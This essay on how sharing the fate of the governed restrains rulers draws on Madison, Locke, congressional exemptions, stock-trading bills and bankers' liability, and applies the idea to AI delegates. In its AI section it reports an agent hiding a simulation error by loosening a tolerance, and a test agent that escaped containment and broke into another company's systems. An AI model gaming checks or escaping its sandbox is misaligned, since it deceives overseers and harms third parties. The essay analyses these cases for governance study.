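# Shared fate between guardians and the governed: what it does, and what could replace it for AI delegates

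## What it means for rulers to share the fate of the ruled

A ruler shares the fate of the ruled when the ruler's decisions affect both. Such a ruler pays the same taxes, answers to the same courts, breathes the same air, and lives through any war they decide to fight. Most people who govern or advise are in this position to some degree. Political writers have long considered this a safeguard, reasoning that people take more care over decisions they will have to live with.

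The safeguard matters wherever one party decides for another. A guardian here is any person or body that others trust to decide for them, such as a legislator, a judge, a king or a medical expert. The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" more narrowly, for the claim that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), he thought it practically impossible for such a class to have the knowledge and virtue required. An AI delegate is an AI system that people have authorized to make or carry out decisions on their behalf. It can hold a guardian's position without having a body, owning a bank account or growing old, so it matters how much a human guardian's good conduct depends on those things.

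Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency to take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a person with full cover has less financial reason to be careful. Braynen (2013) points out in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* that this need not involve bad intentions, since an insured person may simply be reacting to a safer situation, just as people handle an object less carefully when they believe it is less fragile. Braynen still thinks moral hazard needs a moral justification whenever it is a negative externality, meaning that others bear part or all of the cost of someone's behaviour. A minister who borrows heavily and leaves office before the debt comes due imposes such a cost on others.

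The strength of this tendency varies. Braynen cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which examined whether people take better care of themselves when they pay more of their own medical costs. They did not, and their rates of smoking and obesity did not change. The result counts less against the idea of shared fate than it appears to, because full insurance covers a smoker's medical bills but the smoker still gets the lung disease.

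### Four reasons to decide well

Suppose a town's water commissioner can earn a bonus by putting off replacing a worn filter. Several quite different things might prevent the delay.

If the commissioner drinks the town's water, any harm a decision does to it also falls on the commissioner. The degree to which this happens is called exposure. The commissioner may also fear sanctions, which are losses that someone else imposes afterwards, such as dismissal, a fine or prison. A commissioner whose income rises and falls with the whole town's output has a reason to keep the workforce healthy even without drinking the water. The economist Mancur Olson called a large enough stake of this kind an encompassing interest. Finally, the commissioner may value the neighbours' health for its own sake, and would still do so after moving to another town.

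Being exposed to a harm is different from facing a sanction for it, though everyday talk of "skin in the game" doesn't distinguish them. A commissioner with a private filter at home is no longer exposed to bad water but can still lose the job, while one who retires next month still drinks the water but has little to fear from dismissal. A sanction requires somebody to discover the harm, trace it to the right person and have the power to act, whereas bad water makes the commissioner ill without any inquiry. But whoever sets a sanction can make it much more severe than the illness.

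The political theorist Jane Mansbridge has worked out the contrast between sanction and inner motivation most fully. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008) describes two models. In the sanctions model, the interests of representative and constituent conflict, so the constituent has to monitor and punish. In the selection model, the constituent looks for someone who already wants the right things and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, then devotes relatively few resources to monitoring them. Selection is the efficient choice when future decisions are unpredictable, when the representative is hard to monitor, and when the work calls for flexibility. The journal version of the paper adds that the two motivations are always mixed.

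Some people would not rely much on selection. David Hume advised the designers of institutions to assume that every office-holder is a knave who acts only from private interest, and under that assumption they can't rely on office-holders to care about the people they govern. Exposure is appealing partly because it seems to work even on knaves.

### What exposure supplies

Defenders of shared fate say that living under their own decisions gives rulers a motive to govern well and first-hand information about the effects, and gives the governed a reason to accept those decisions. A guardian could provide one of these benefits without the others.

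Rousseau stated the motive most simply in the passage of *The Social Contract* that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5* reprints. When every member gives himself up wholly to the community, he argues, the conditions are the same for all, so nobody has an interest in making them burdensome to others. (Federalist 57, one of the 1788 essays defending the proposed US Constitution, relied on a similar idea about members of the House of Representatives.) Rousseau's argument requires the law to burden everyone equally, which identical wording doesn't guarantee. A rule that ends night buses applies to everyone, but it doesn't burden an official who has a car. In *On Inequality*, Rousseau set a stricter standard. He wished for a country where sovereign and people had a single interest, and thought this possible only if they were the same person. No representative government meets that standard, so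 in practice rulers' exposure to their own laws is a matter of degree.

Shared fate can help even unselfish rulers by giving them information. A well-meaning commissioner who drinks the tap water notices a bad taste before any report arrives. John Dewey's worry about expert rule was also about information. In a passage from *The Public and Its Problems* that AZ Quotes reproduces, he held that government by experts whom the masses cannot inform of their needs can only be an oligarchy run for the few. But his remedy was better debate, discussion and persuasion, which let people tell experts what they need without the experts having to share their fate. Personal experience is also a sample of one, so a commissioner whose street has the newest pipes in town may miss problems elsewhere.

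Sharing the fate of the ruled is also thought to make rulers' decisions easier to accept. People may put up with rationing more readily, for example, when they can see the minister in the queue. Rost's survey of theories of legitimacy includes a possible basis for this. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, and a minister's place in the queue is easy to recognise. The survey also covers David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. It would be a similar mistake to infer that right from shared suffering, since living under his own harsh laws doesn't give a usurper the right to rule. People may also accept authority on other grounds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties public recognition to whether governance appears reasoned,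 authored and answerable, meaning that people can follow its justifications, identify its source and have a decision reconsidered. None of those requires the decider to share the outcome. Of the three services, this seems the easiest for other arrangements to take over, though people who have just lost their savings might disagree.

### A model of the exposed official

A little arithmetic shows how far the motive reaches. Let a decision bring an official a private gain *b* and do harm *h* to each of *N* people. The official personally bears *e* times *h*, where *e* is the exposure and runs from 0 (none of the harm) to 1 (as much as anyone else). An official who looks only to personal gain and loss holds back when

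*e* × *h* > *b*.

That condition does not depend on the number of victims, *N*. If an act harms a million people by 10 dollars each and earns an official 500 dollars, the total harm is 10 million dollars. An official with full exposure loses only 10 dollars, so the official goes ahead and ends up 490 dollars better off. With *e* at its maximum and *b* at 500 dollars, the official will go ahead with any harm below 500 dollars per person, which for a million people means total damage of up to half a billion dollars.

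If the harm is instead ruin, which the official would pay a million dollars to avoid, even very slight exposure stops the decision, since anything above *e* = 0.0005 is enough.

| Harm to each person | Exposure *e* | Official's own loss | Total harm to a million people | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | $0 | $10 million | goes ahead |
| $10 | 1 | $10 | $10 million | goes ahead |
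| $499 | 1 | $499 | $499 million | goes ahead |
| $1,000,000 | 0 | $0 | $1 trillion | goes ahead |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | $1,000 | $1 trillion | holds back |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1 trillion | holds back |

Full exposure therefore restrains grave personal harms far better than small ones spread widely. It should deter a commissioner tempted to let poison into the supply, but do little to stop one tempted to add a few dollars to every bill.

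Death belongs in the same category as ruin, but most policies that kill do so by adding a small risk for everybody, and in a calculation of expected loss, a small chance of a grave harm counts much like a small harm. Suppose the decision gives each of the million people, including the official, a one in 10,000 chance of dying, and the official again values staying alive at a million dollars. The official's expected loss is 100 dollars, which is less than 500, so an official who calculates this way goes ahead, and about a hundred people die. Real officials may well fear death more than this calculation assumes, in which case exposure works better than it does in the model.

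The same 10-dollar harm can be used to compare the other three sources of good conduct. An official who bears a share of the town's total loss (an encompassing interest) will hold back if that share is above one part in 20,000, because one 20,000th of 10 million dollars is 500 dollars, the amount the official stands to gain. The same threshold applies to care, so an official who weighs each stranger's loss at more than one 20,000th of a personal loss will also hold back. Both effects grow with the number of victims, unlike exposure. The calculation for care assumes that concern adds up across people, so that a million victims weigh a million times as much as one, and human sympathy may not be that orderly. The size of a sanction depends on whoever sets it. A fine of 5,000 dollars with a one in five chance of being caught costs the official 1,000 dollars in expectation, which would be enough.

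### Why an AI delegate raises the question

In November 2026, people argued publicly about handing decisions to machines. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more intelligent than people). Meta's AI chief and OpenAI's chief executive opposed this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will to AI. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations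 to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Amodei's line leaves a great deal of delegation permitted. A system that designs a drug from beginning to end makes many choices, and patients will suffer if those choices are bad. So the question of shared fate arises even for people who reject any handover of government.

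An AI delegate running the waterworks does not drink the water. It lacks what philosophers call inherent vulnerability, the fragility that belongs to being human. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as bodily need, susceptibility to illness and injury, emotional openness, mortality and dependence on care. For harms that work through the body, *e* is zero, so exposure alone can never meet the condition for holding back if there is anything to gain by going ahead.

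An AI delegate may have an incentive to act badly even though it has no money at stake. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. Loosening a numerical tolerance would let the run finish but hide the error that made it fail. In his example, if the deployment rewards finishing strongly enough, the agent may foresee the damage and choose the shortcut anyway. Foresight makes the agent more competent but doesn't give it a future of its own to protect. A scientist who took the same shortcut would know that they might personally suffer the consequences.

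Sanction works little better on this account, because an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben classes these as repairs to a component and says the real consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. His main case is an OpenAI test in July 2026, in which an agent escaped its test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days. The damage fell on Hugging Face, not the agent. But the agent's lack of a personal stake is a weak explanation for what happened, since OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced exploitation, had lowered its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment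 that failed.

That leaves something like care, or at least a reliable disposition to act as a caring guardian would. DeBardeleben compares alignment, the training of AI systems to behave acceptably, to moral formation in people, and denies that it can replace accountability. Mansbridge's selection model may offer more hope, because selection is favoured over sanction when decisions are unpredictable, monitoring is difficult and flexibility is needed, as is the case with many AI delegates. But selection works only when the people choosing can verify a candidate's competence and honesty. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system this relationship could be reversed, since the system would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. A town can look into a commissioner's past and ask former colleagues, but it would have to judge such a delegate largely on evidence that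 the delegate could interpret better than the town could.

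## Laws that bind the people who make them

A simple way to expose lawmakers to the effects of their own decisions is to make them obey the laws they pass. The classic defence is *The Federalist 57*, which a New York newspaper printed on 19 February 1788. (Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but historians generally credit Madison.) It answered critics who charged that members of the new House of Representatives would come from the class with the least sympathy for ordinary people, and would sacrifice the many to enrich the few.

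### Madison's five ties

Madison starts with who votes and who can stand. The voters are the great body of the people, and candidates face no test of wealth, birth, religion or profession. He then lists five things that should keep representatives faithful once they are in office:

1. Voters will have picked them for their good qualities, so they will probably take their promises seriously.
2. People who receive an honour feel grateful, which gives them at least a temporary affection for those who bestowed it.
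3. Pride and vanity attach them to the system that raised them, and most have more to hope for from the people's favour than from overthrowing the people's authority.
4. Frequent elections remind them that their power will end, that voters will review how they used it, and that they will sink back to their old level unless they have earned another term.
5. They can make no law that will not have its "full operation on themselves and their friends", as well as on everyone else.

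Of Madison's safeguards, only the rule that lawmakers must live under their own laws is exposure. Elections are a sanction, gratitude is close to care, and trusting voters to pick people who already mean well anticipates Mansbridge's selection model by two centuries. Madison relied most on elections, and thought that good character, gratitude and ambition would be "very insufficient" without them. But he also called the rule about laws one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people. It gives them common interests and sympathies, without which he believed any government degenerates into tyranny.

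The tie is stronger if legislators also care about their friends' losses, though less than one might hope. The earlier official, with 500 dollars to gain and 10 dollars to lose, would need 50 friends for the losses to outweigh the gain, even if each friend's loss mattered as much as the official's own (51 losses of 10 dollars come to 510). Legislators' friends also tend to have similar incomes and jobs, so a law that doesn't affect a legislator often won't affect the friends either.

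Madison himself raises the obvious objection that the House, which writes the laws, could exempt its own members. He answers that the spirit of the whole system, the nature of just and constitutional laws, and "above all" the vigilance of the American people would prevent this. He adds that if the people ever became so debased as to tolerate a law that bound them but not the legislature, they would tolerate anything except liberty.

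A legislature can vote to exempt itself from a bad law, which a water commissioner can't do with bad water. Someone outside the legislature therefore has to notice the exemption and punish it, usually with defeat at the next election. Shared exposure was attractive because it worked without any inquiry or judge, and legal exposure loses most of that advantage.

One of Madison's own examples also fits his argument poorly. In Britain, a county member of the House of Commons had to own land worth £600 a year, and a borough member half as much. These men lived unlike most of their countrymen, yet Madison says they could not be accused of ruining the many to raise up the few. If he was right, a legislature can behave tolerably with little shared fate. But he may have been too generous to a Parliament that had recently taxed American colonists who could not vote for its members.

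### Where the idea came from

The argument was about a century old when Madison used it. Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), describes representatives whom the people choose for a time and who afterwards "return into the ordinary state of subjects". He argues that because they must live under the laws they made once the assembly breaks up, they have a further reason to make those laws for the public good. Locke's version is stronger than Madison's in one respect, since former legislators can't vote to repeal a law that burdens them, as sitting ones can.

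Locke traced almost all the evils of monarchy to the notion that a prince has an interest separate from the community's. In a legislature, he feared a change that would set up one party and subject everyone else unequally. Like Madison, he relied on the people for enforcement, but by more drastic means. If a legislature sets out to enslave or destroy the people, no judge on earth can decide between them, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant that they may resist. He argued that this would not cause constant disorder, because people don't resist until the majority feels the harm and is weary of it. For the same reason, the threat of resistance does little to stop lawmakers from exempting themselves from a law when the exemption barely harms most people.

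Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), built the safeguard into the definition of law. He held that a society exists only because its members' interests agree at some point, and that it should be governed solely on the basis of this common interest. A law, for him, is a decision by the whole people about the whole people. It deals with subjects as a body and with actions in the abstract, never with a particular person. An act that excused certain legislators by name would therefore not be a law at all. (He also wanted an outsider to draft a new state's first laws, which seems to pull the other way.)

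Rousseau allowed the law to create privileges, and even classes of citizens, as long as it did not name the individuals who belonged to them. An assembly of landowners could meet that condition while exempting "owners of more than 500 acres" from a tax. The danger is smaller when the whole people legislates, as Rousseau intended, because those who would have to pay the tax also vote on it. When a few hundred representatives legislate for millions, they know whether the exemption would cover them.

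### Sixty years of exemptions

Congress tested Madison's prediction in the twentieth century by exempting itself from laws that protected other workers. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected workers who wanted to form unions, but its definition of an employer excluded the federal government, including Congress. Congress also exempted its own offices from the minimum-wage law of 1938, the job-discrimination rules of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the workplace safety law of 1970. Before 1995, legislative employees largely lacked the federal job protections that workers had in private firms, state and local government and the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026).

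The 1935 exclusion covered government employers generally, so it was hardly designed to favour legislators. Legislators also had a respectable reason to exempt their own offices from later laws. If an agency under the president could investigate a senator's staff, the president would gain leverage over the senator. Still, Americans tolerated for sixty years what Madison had said a free people would never tolerate, and they continued to value liberty. The exemptions harmed congressional staff, a small group, and most voters had little reason to notice.

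The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 ended most of these exemptions. It gave legislative staff the main federal protections against discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and military service. It covered family and medical leave, workplace safety, notice of layoffs and collective bargaining, though bargaining followed the rules for federal employees rather than the 1935 Act. It also applies to bodies outside the two chambers, such as the Capitol Police and the Congressional Budget Office.

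The Act also made Madison's principle a routine duty for congressional committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee that reports a bill on terms of employment must say how the bill applies to the legislative branch or why it doesn't. Each chamber can change this requirement as easily as any of its other rules.

Some gaps remained. Congress set up a separate body, now the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, to handle discrimination complaints against its own offices, instead of using the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles most such complaints elsewhere. That office can't issue substantive regulations under most of the discrimination laws, and where it can, Congress has to approve them. It last submitted rules on service members' job rights in 2023, and Congress had not acted on them by May 2026. Because the 1995 Act dealt with employment,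 it also left Congress outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from executive agencies.

### Who pays when a member breaks the law

A law can bind legislators while someone else pays when they break it. In 2017 journalists reported that the US Treasury had funded confidential settlements of harassment claims against members of Congress. Congress reformed the system in December 2018. Until then, staff had to go through counselling and mediation and then wait before they could sue. Mediation now requires both sides' agreement. Staff have 180 days to file a claim, and can then seek a confidential hearing or sue in federal court.

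The reform also made members repay some awards. As the Congressional Research Service described the rules in May 2026, a Treasury account generally pays first. Members must then reimburse it for certain awards and settlements where they personally harassed someone or retaliated against someone for complaining of harassment. The statute does not require them to reimburse it for other kinds of discrimination, so if a member refuses to promote an aide because of her race, taxpayers can end up paying the award.

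A House rule for the 2025–2026 Congress partly fills the gap. It stops the responsible committee from approving a discrimination settlement over a member's own conduct unless the member agrees to repay the Treasury. The rule covers settlements but not court awards, and a new House can drop it. A pending bill, H.R. 8126, would add a repayment requirement to the statute for every kind of employment discrimination claim against a member personally.

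The amounts are small. For 2025 the Congressional Research Service lists one payment of $98,650 from a House office, none from Senate offices and about $257,000 from other legislative bodies. This could reflect little discrimination or few complaints. A legislator would barely notice such payments as a taxpayer, since each resident's share would be a few hundredths of a cent even if the public bore the whole House payment. The member responsible would notice the loss only if they had to repay it personally, which is a sanction rather than exposure.

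### Putting members on the public's insurance

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress tried to expose its own members to the law they were making. The Act set up exchanges, marketplaces where people without other cover can buy health insurance. It also allowed the government to offer members and their personal staff, as employees, only plans that the Act created or that an exchange sold. The exchanges were optional for most of the public, so legislators bound themselves more tightly than the people they governed.

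Even so, members of Congress were only partly exposed. In 2013 the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employees' benefits, decided that the government could keep paying an employer's share of their premiums. Members get an exchange plan's deductibles and choice of doctors, but a self-employed person buying from an exchange has no employer to share the premium and depends on tax credits that vary with income. This arrangement probably does more to inform members about problems than to motivate them to fix them. They will hear about a confusing website or a missing hospital, but a rise in premiums that forces a shopkeeper to drop her cover would only irritate them.

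### The fight over stock trading

Members of Congress learn market-moving secrets through their work. A 2012 law, the STOCK Act, makes explicit that the ban on insider trading covers them, as it does everyone else, and requires them to report their trades. Yet Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) notes that enforcement is rare. An equal rule achieves little when one group has far better opportunities to break it, so reformers want a stricter rule for officials alone. In the earlier model, such a rule reduces *b*, the private gain from deciding badly, but doesn't change *e*, officials' exposure to bad laws.

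As of 5 December 2026, members of Congress can still buy and sell individual stocks, as long as they disclose each trade within 30 days of receiving notice of it and within 45 days of the trade itself. In July the House passed a bill to restrict such trading, but the bill also required voters to show photo ID, and Senate Democrats blocked it on 30 September. Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that members of both parties admitted the bill was not a full ban, since they could still profit from selling stocks.

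Republican leaders brought back a version in December but pulled the vote on the 1st, when some of their own members objected that it was too weak. It still did not require anyone to sell stocks they already owned (Griffiths, 2026, *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*). Three days later, two Republicans unveiled broader bills (WGAU, 2026, *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, Supreme Court*).

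| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill (Senate) | Lawmakers, president, vice president, their spouses and dependent children | No trading or owning of stocks | Passed committee in 2025, no floor vote |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Lawmakers | Sell stocks within 90 days of taking office | No committee hearing |
| Stop Insider Trading Act, July version | Lawmakers, spouses and dependent children | No new purchases; may keep stocks, or sell with 7 to 14 days' notice | House passed it 232–198; Senate vote of 53–47 fell short of the 60 needed |
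| Steil bill, 4 December | Lawmakers, president, vice president, Supreme Court, spouses and dependent children | No new purchases; at least 7 days' notice of sales | Sponsor expects a House vote the following week |
| Luna bill, 4 December | A wider range of federal and court officials | Also bans cryptocurrency trading | Sponsor expects a House vote on 9 December |

The penalties in the July bill would not have deterred a calculating member unless detection was very likely. A violator would have lost the net gain plus either $2,000 or 10 percent of the transaction's value, whichever was greater. Suppose a member buys $100,000 of stock on inside knowledge and makes $30,000. The member keeps the $30,000 if nobody notices, but gives it up and pays another $10,000 if caught. On average, the purchase is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 75 percent. A prosecution for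 insider trading would bring a far heavier penalty, but those are rare too. The House and Senate ethics committees, whose members are themselves legislators, would have imposed the bill's penalties.

The July bill sensibly exempted widely held investment funds. A member who owns shares in one drug company gains from favouring it, while a member who owns a fund covering the whole market gains a little when business in general does well, which is at least closer to what the public wants.

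Madison's vigilant public does seem to be pushing. WGAU reports that more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms called government corruption "crucial" to their vote for Congress, a larger share than said the same of the cost of living. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to be the next Speaker, has promised that House Democrats will pass a comprehensive stock-trading ban in January. But the STOCK Act passed fourteen years ago, and disputes over who else the ban should cover caused much of the recent delay. An earlier bipartisan effort in the House fell apart when Democratic leaders insisted on including the president and vice president. Even a sincere demand for a broader law can leave everyone uncovered for another year.

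### General in form, uneven in effect

Even if Congress closed every exemption, a law could still not affect lawmakers because of their age, wealth or occupation, just as ending night buses doesn't affect an official with a car. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, for example, requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that it covers congressional employees. A hypothetical amendment could weaken it by letting employers refuse extra breaks to pregnant workers who stand all day.

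A 62-year-old congressman will never need such a break. His daughter, who would count among Madison's "friends," might need one, but if she is a lawyer with her own office, she can sit down whenever she likes. A pregnant congresswoman might need one too, but she runs her own office and has no supervisor to refuse her. A wealthy member could stop working for a few months, so the proposal binds all of them equally without hurting any of them.

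Weakening the existing Act would in fact help members of Congress slightly. They are employers, and the Act requires their offices to accommodate pregnant staff, so a weaker Act would make those offices easier to run. This difficulty applies generally to the 1995 reform, which subjects members to employment law as employers and so teaches them the burdens of complying with it. Madison's tie restrains oppression only when legislators are among the people a law could oppress.

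Suppose a government authorizes an AI delegate to write the detailed rules on breaks. The delegate has no body, so it can't be pregnant or tire from standing. It doesn't live on wages, and no supervisor could dismiss it for sitting down. It has no property, so it would bear no part of an employer's costs or of the taxes that support a worker who has to quit, and it has no daughter whom the law could affect. A human legislator could feel the law's effects in any of these ways, but the delegate's exposure is zero however the rule is worded. Declaring that the rule binds "all persons and all AI systems" would make it more general than anything Madison had in mind, but it would give the delegate no more reason to get the rule right.

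Locke's remedy also fails for AI delegates. A representative who loses office may have to take a job under the rules they wrote, but an AI delegate that is switched off never has to work under its own rules.

A human legislature also benefits from the differences among its members. Among several hundred people, there will probably be someone who has worked on her feet while pregnant, or whose sister has, and she can tell the others what the proposal would do. A thousand copies of one AI delegate would include no such member. The delegate could survey pregnant workers, and might well learn more than Congress would from one colleague's story. Surveys can therefore replace the information that exposure provides, but binding the delegate to its own rules would still give it no motive to act on what it learned.

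## Making experts and managers bear their own losses

Fund managers, builders and doctors don't make laws that they could be required to live under, but they can be exposed to losses in other ways. A client can insist that a fund manager invest her own savings in the fund, and a court can make a builder pay for a house that falls down. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis proposed a general rule in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some damage too. They consider the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Taleb later brought the idea to a wide readership in his 2018 book *Skin in the Game*.

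Their favourite example is a law in the code of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon about 3,800 years ago. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the law required the builder's death. A builder knows more about a house than the client or any inspector, and the foundations are the best place to cut corners because nobody can see them. The law gives the builder a reason to make them sound, so nobody has to inspect them.

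Executing the builder is a punishment, whereas a builder who had to live in the house would be exposed to the collapse itself. Taleb and Sandis use "skin in the game" for both, and for loss of reputation. The difference hardly matters with houses, because everyone knows who built the one that fell, but it matters more in finance, where the person responsible can be hard to identify.

The penalty can differ in kind from the harm. Taleb and Sandis cite a discussion of "an eye for an eye" in the Babylonian Talmud, which considers an attacker who is already blind. Under a literal rule he could go on injuring other people's eyes and lose nothing, so the penalty has to be something else, such as compensation. A literal rule would fail in the same way for any bodily injury an AI delegate caused, because the AI has no body to injure.

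### A strategy that usually makes money

Taleb and Sandis worry most about losses that are rare and very large. Suppose an investment strategy gains 1 (say, a million dollars) in 99 years out of 100 and loses 150 in the other year. On average it loses money:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51 a year.

A manager who receives 20 percent of the gains and bears none of the losses expects to make 0.198 a year, so she takes the strategy. If she also bears 20 percent of the losses, she expects to lose 0.102 a year and declines. With the same 20 percent of the gains, she would decline if she bore anything above 13.2 percent of the losses.

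Clients can't easily protect themselves by watching results. The strategy has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a loss. Until a loss occurs, its record will look better than that of an honest manager who reliably gains 0.5 a year, so a client who compared the two would hire the wrong manager.

Taleb and Sandis derive a more general version. A manager takes a share *γ* of each year's gain until the first loss ends the arrangement. If *F* is the chance of a good year and *G* is the average gain in a good year, the manager's expected total is roughly

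*γ* × *G* × *F* / (1 − *F*).

In the example this comes to 0.2 × 1 × 99, or 19.8. The size of the loss isn't in the formula, so the manager would expect the same 19.8 from a strategy that lost 15,000 instead of 150. She does best by making losses rarer, even if that makes them much bigger.

Clients also tend to give successful managers more money, which makes the problem worse. Taleb and Sandis calculate a case in which the strategy succeeds in nine periods out of ten. If the amount at stake grows at a rate of 0.3 per period, the manager's expected reward is about eighty times what it would be with a constant amount. They cite the mortgage lender IndyMac as a real example, whose risks kept growing until it failed in the subprime crisis.

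### Removing bad risk-takers

Taleb and Sandis argue that in the short term, skin in the game stops people who hide risks deliberately, like the manager above, and in the long term it removes those who have fooled themselves. A bad driver shares the risk of a crash, so bad drivers eventually leave the road and stop killing others. Likewise, an unskilled forecaster who bets on his own forecasts will eventually go bankrupt. This removal doesn't depend on anyone responding to incentives or even understanding them.

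The long term may be very long. The table is based on the assumptions that every manager leaves the business after a first loss and that managers' losses are independent of each other.

| Chance of a loss each year | Still in business after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Removal works well against a strategy that fails about once a decade, but hardly at all against the rare disasters that most worry Taleb and Sandis. If a strategy fails once a century, removing half the managers who use it would take 69 years. Each removal also costs the clients 150, and some of the managers removed will be careful ones who had bad luck. If many managers hold the same investments, they will lose money at the same time and be removed only after the crash.

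This part of the argument applies to AI delegates more easily than the part about incentives, because removing a system works even if the system doesn't fear it. Its owner can withdraw any model that causes a serious loss. A thousand copies making separate decisions would also gather a thousand years of experience in one year, enough to reveal a once-a-century failure about ten times. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so all the failures might happen on the same day.

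### Bankers with more or less to lose

Bankers' personal liability used to vary a good deal, so historians can test whether it made them careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under older marriage laws, a husband's creditors could often claim property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected such property for newly married couples. Two bankers could therefore do the same job with different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

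Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more heavily relative to their capital and were slower to admit losses. They made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Managers who married after the law were probably younger, which might explain some of the risk-taking. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause.

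California's state banks in the 1890s provide similar evidence. Their shareholders had unlimited liability, so a bank president who owned shares could lose personal property if the bank failed. Anderson, Choi and Rhee found that presidents with more personal liability ran their banks more conservatively, and that these banks had fewer runs and failures in the Panic of 1893. According to the economist Sasha Indarte's review (in *CEO Ownership, Risk Management, and Bank Runs at Unlimited Liability Banks*), an increase of one standard deviation in the president's liability, roughly the typical difference between banks, was associated with a drop of 13 percentage points in the share of loans that were unsecured.

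Mitchener and Richardson, in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with limited liability took on more debt and risk, especially where the state also made them join the federal deposit insurance scheme. Insured depositors have little reason to check on their bank, so in those states neither the owners nor the depositors had as much to lose.

Wall Street's investment banks gave up unlimited liability much later. Many were partnerships until the 1970s or after, so their managing partners could lose their personal fortunes. In 1985, Bear Stearns, which would collapse in 2008, announced that it would sell shares to the public. An analyst regretted the change, telling the *New York Times* that partners with their own money at stake were more prudent.

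In *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026) tested the analyst's view on underwriting, in which a bank buys a company's new shares or bonds and resells them to investors. They compared banks that moved to limited liability with similar banks that kept their legal form, over the four years before and after each move. The banks that moved took on younger companies and more technology companies, and the credit ratings of their bond clients fell by about one notch. Banks that sold shares to the public without changing their liability did not show this pattern.

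Only six banks in the main comparison switched to limited liability, and they chose to do so, so Diao and colleagues don't claim to have proved that limited liability caused them to back riskier companies. They also found no evidence that these banks checked their clients less carefully. A bank that backs riskier companies isn't necessarily doing its job worse, and some of those companies may have deserved the money.

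### Estate agents and doctors

Selling one's own house is a purer case of exposure than the bankers' liability, because the seller bears the loss from a low price without creditors having to enforce it. An American estate agent who sells a client's house typically keeps about 1.5 percent of the price, after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and the firm. If more advertising and viewings raise the price by $10,000, the agent gets only $150.

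Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the houses real estate agents sold for clients with the ones they sold for themselves. The data covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, and agents owned roughly 3,300 of the houses, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* With location, condition and other features held constant, agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

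The gap was wider where agents had a greater information advantage, which fits the idea that they were using it. They evidently knew how to get a higher price, but 1.5 percent of that price wasn't enough to make them wait for it when selling a client's house. Part of the gap may have other causes, since some clients may have wanted a quick sale and agents may own better houses in ways that the data miss.

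Doctors who become patients provide evidence about a different question, though the case looks similar. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) used records from California and Texas to study childbirth. Mothers who were doctors were about 10 percent less likely to have a Caesarean section than comparable mothers, and only a quarter of that gap arose because the two groups went to different providers. The doctors also had better health outcomes.

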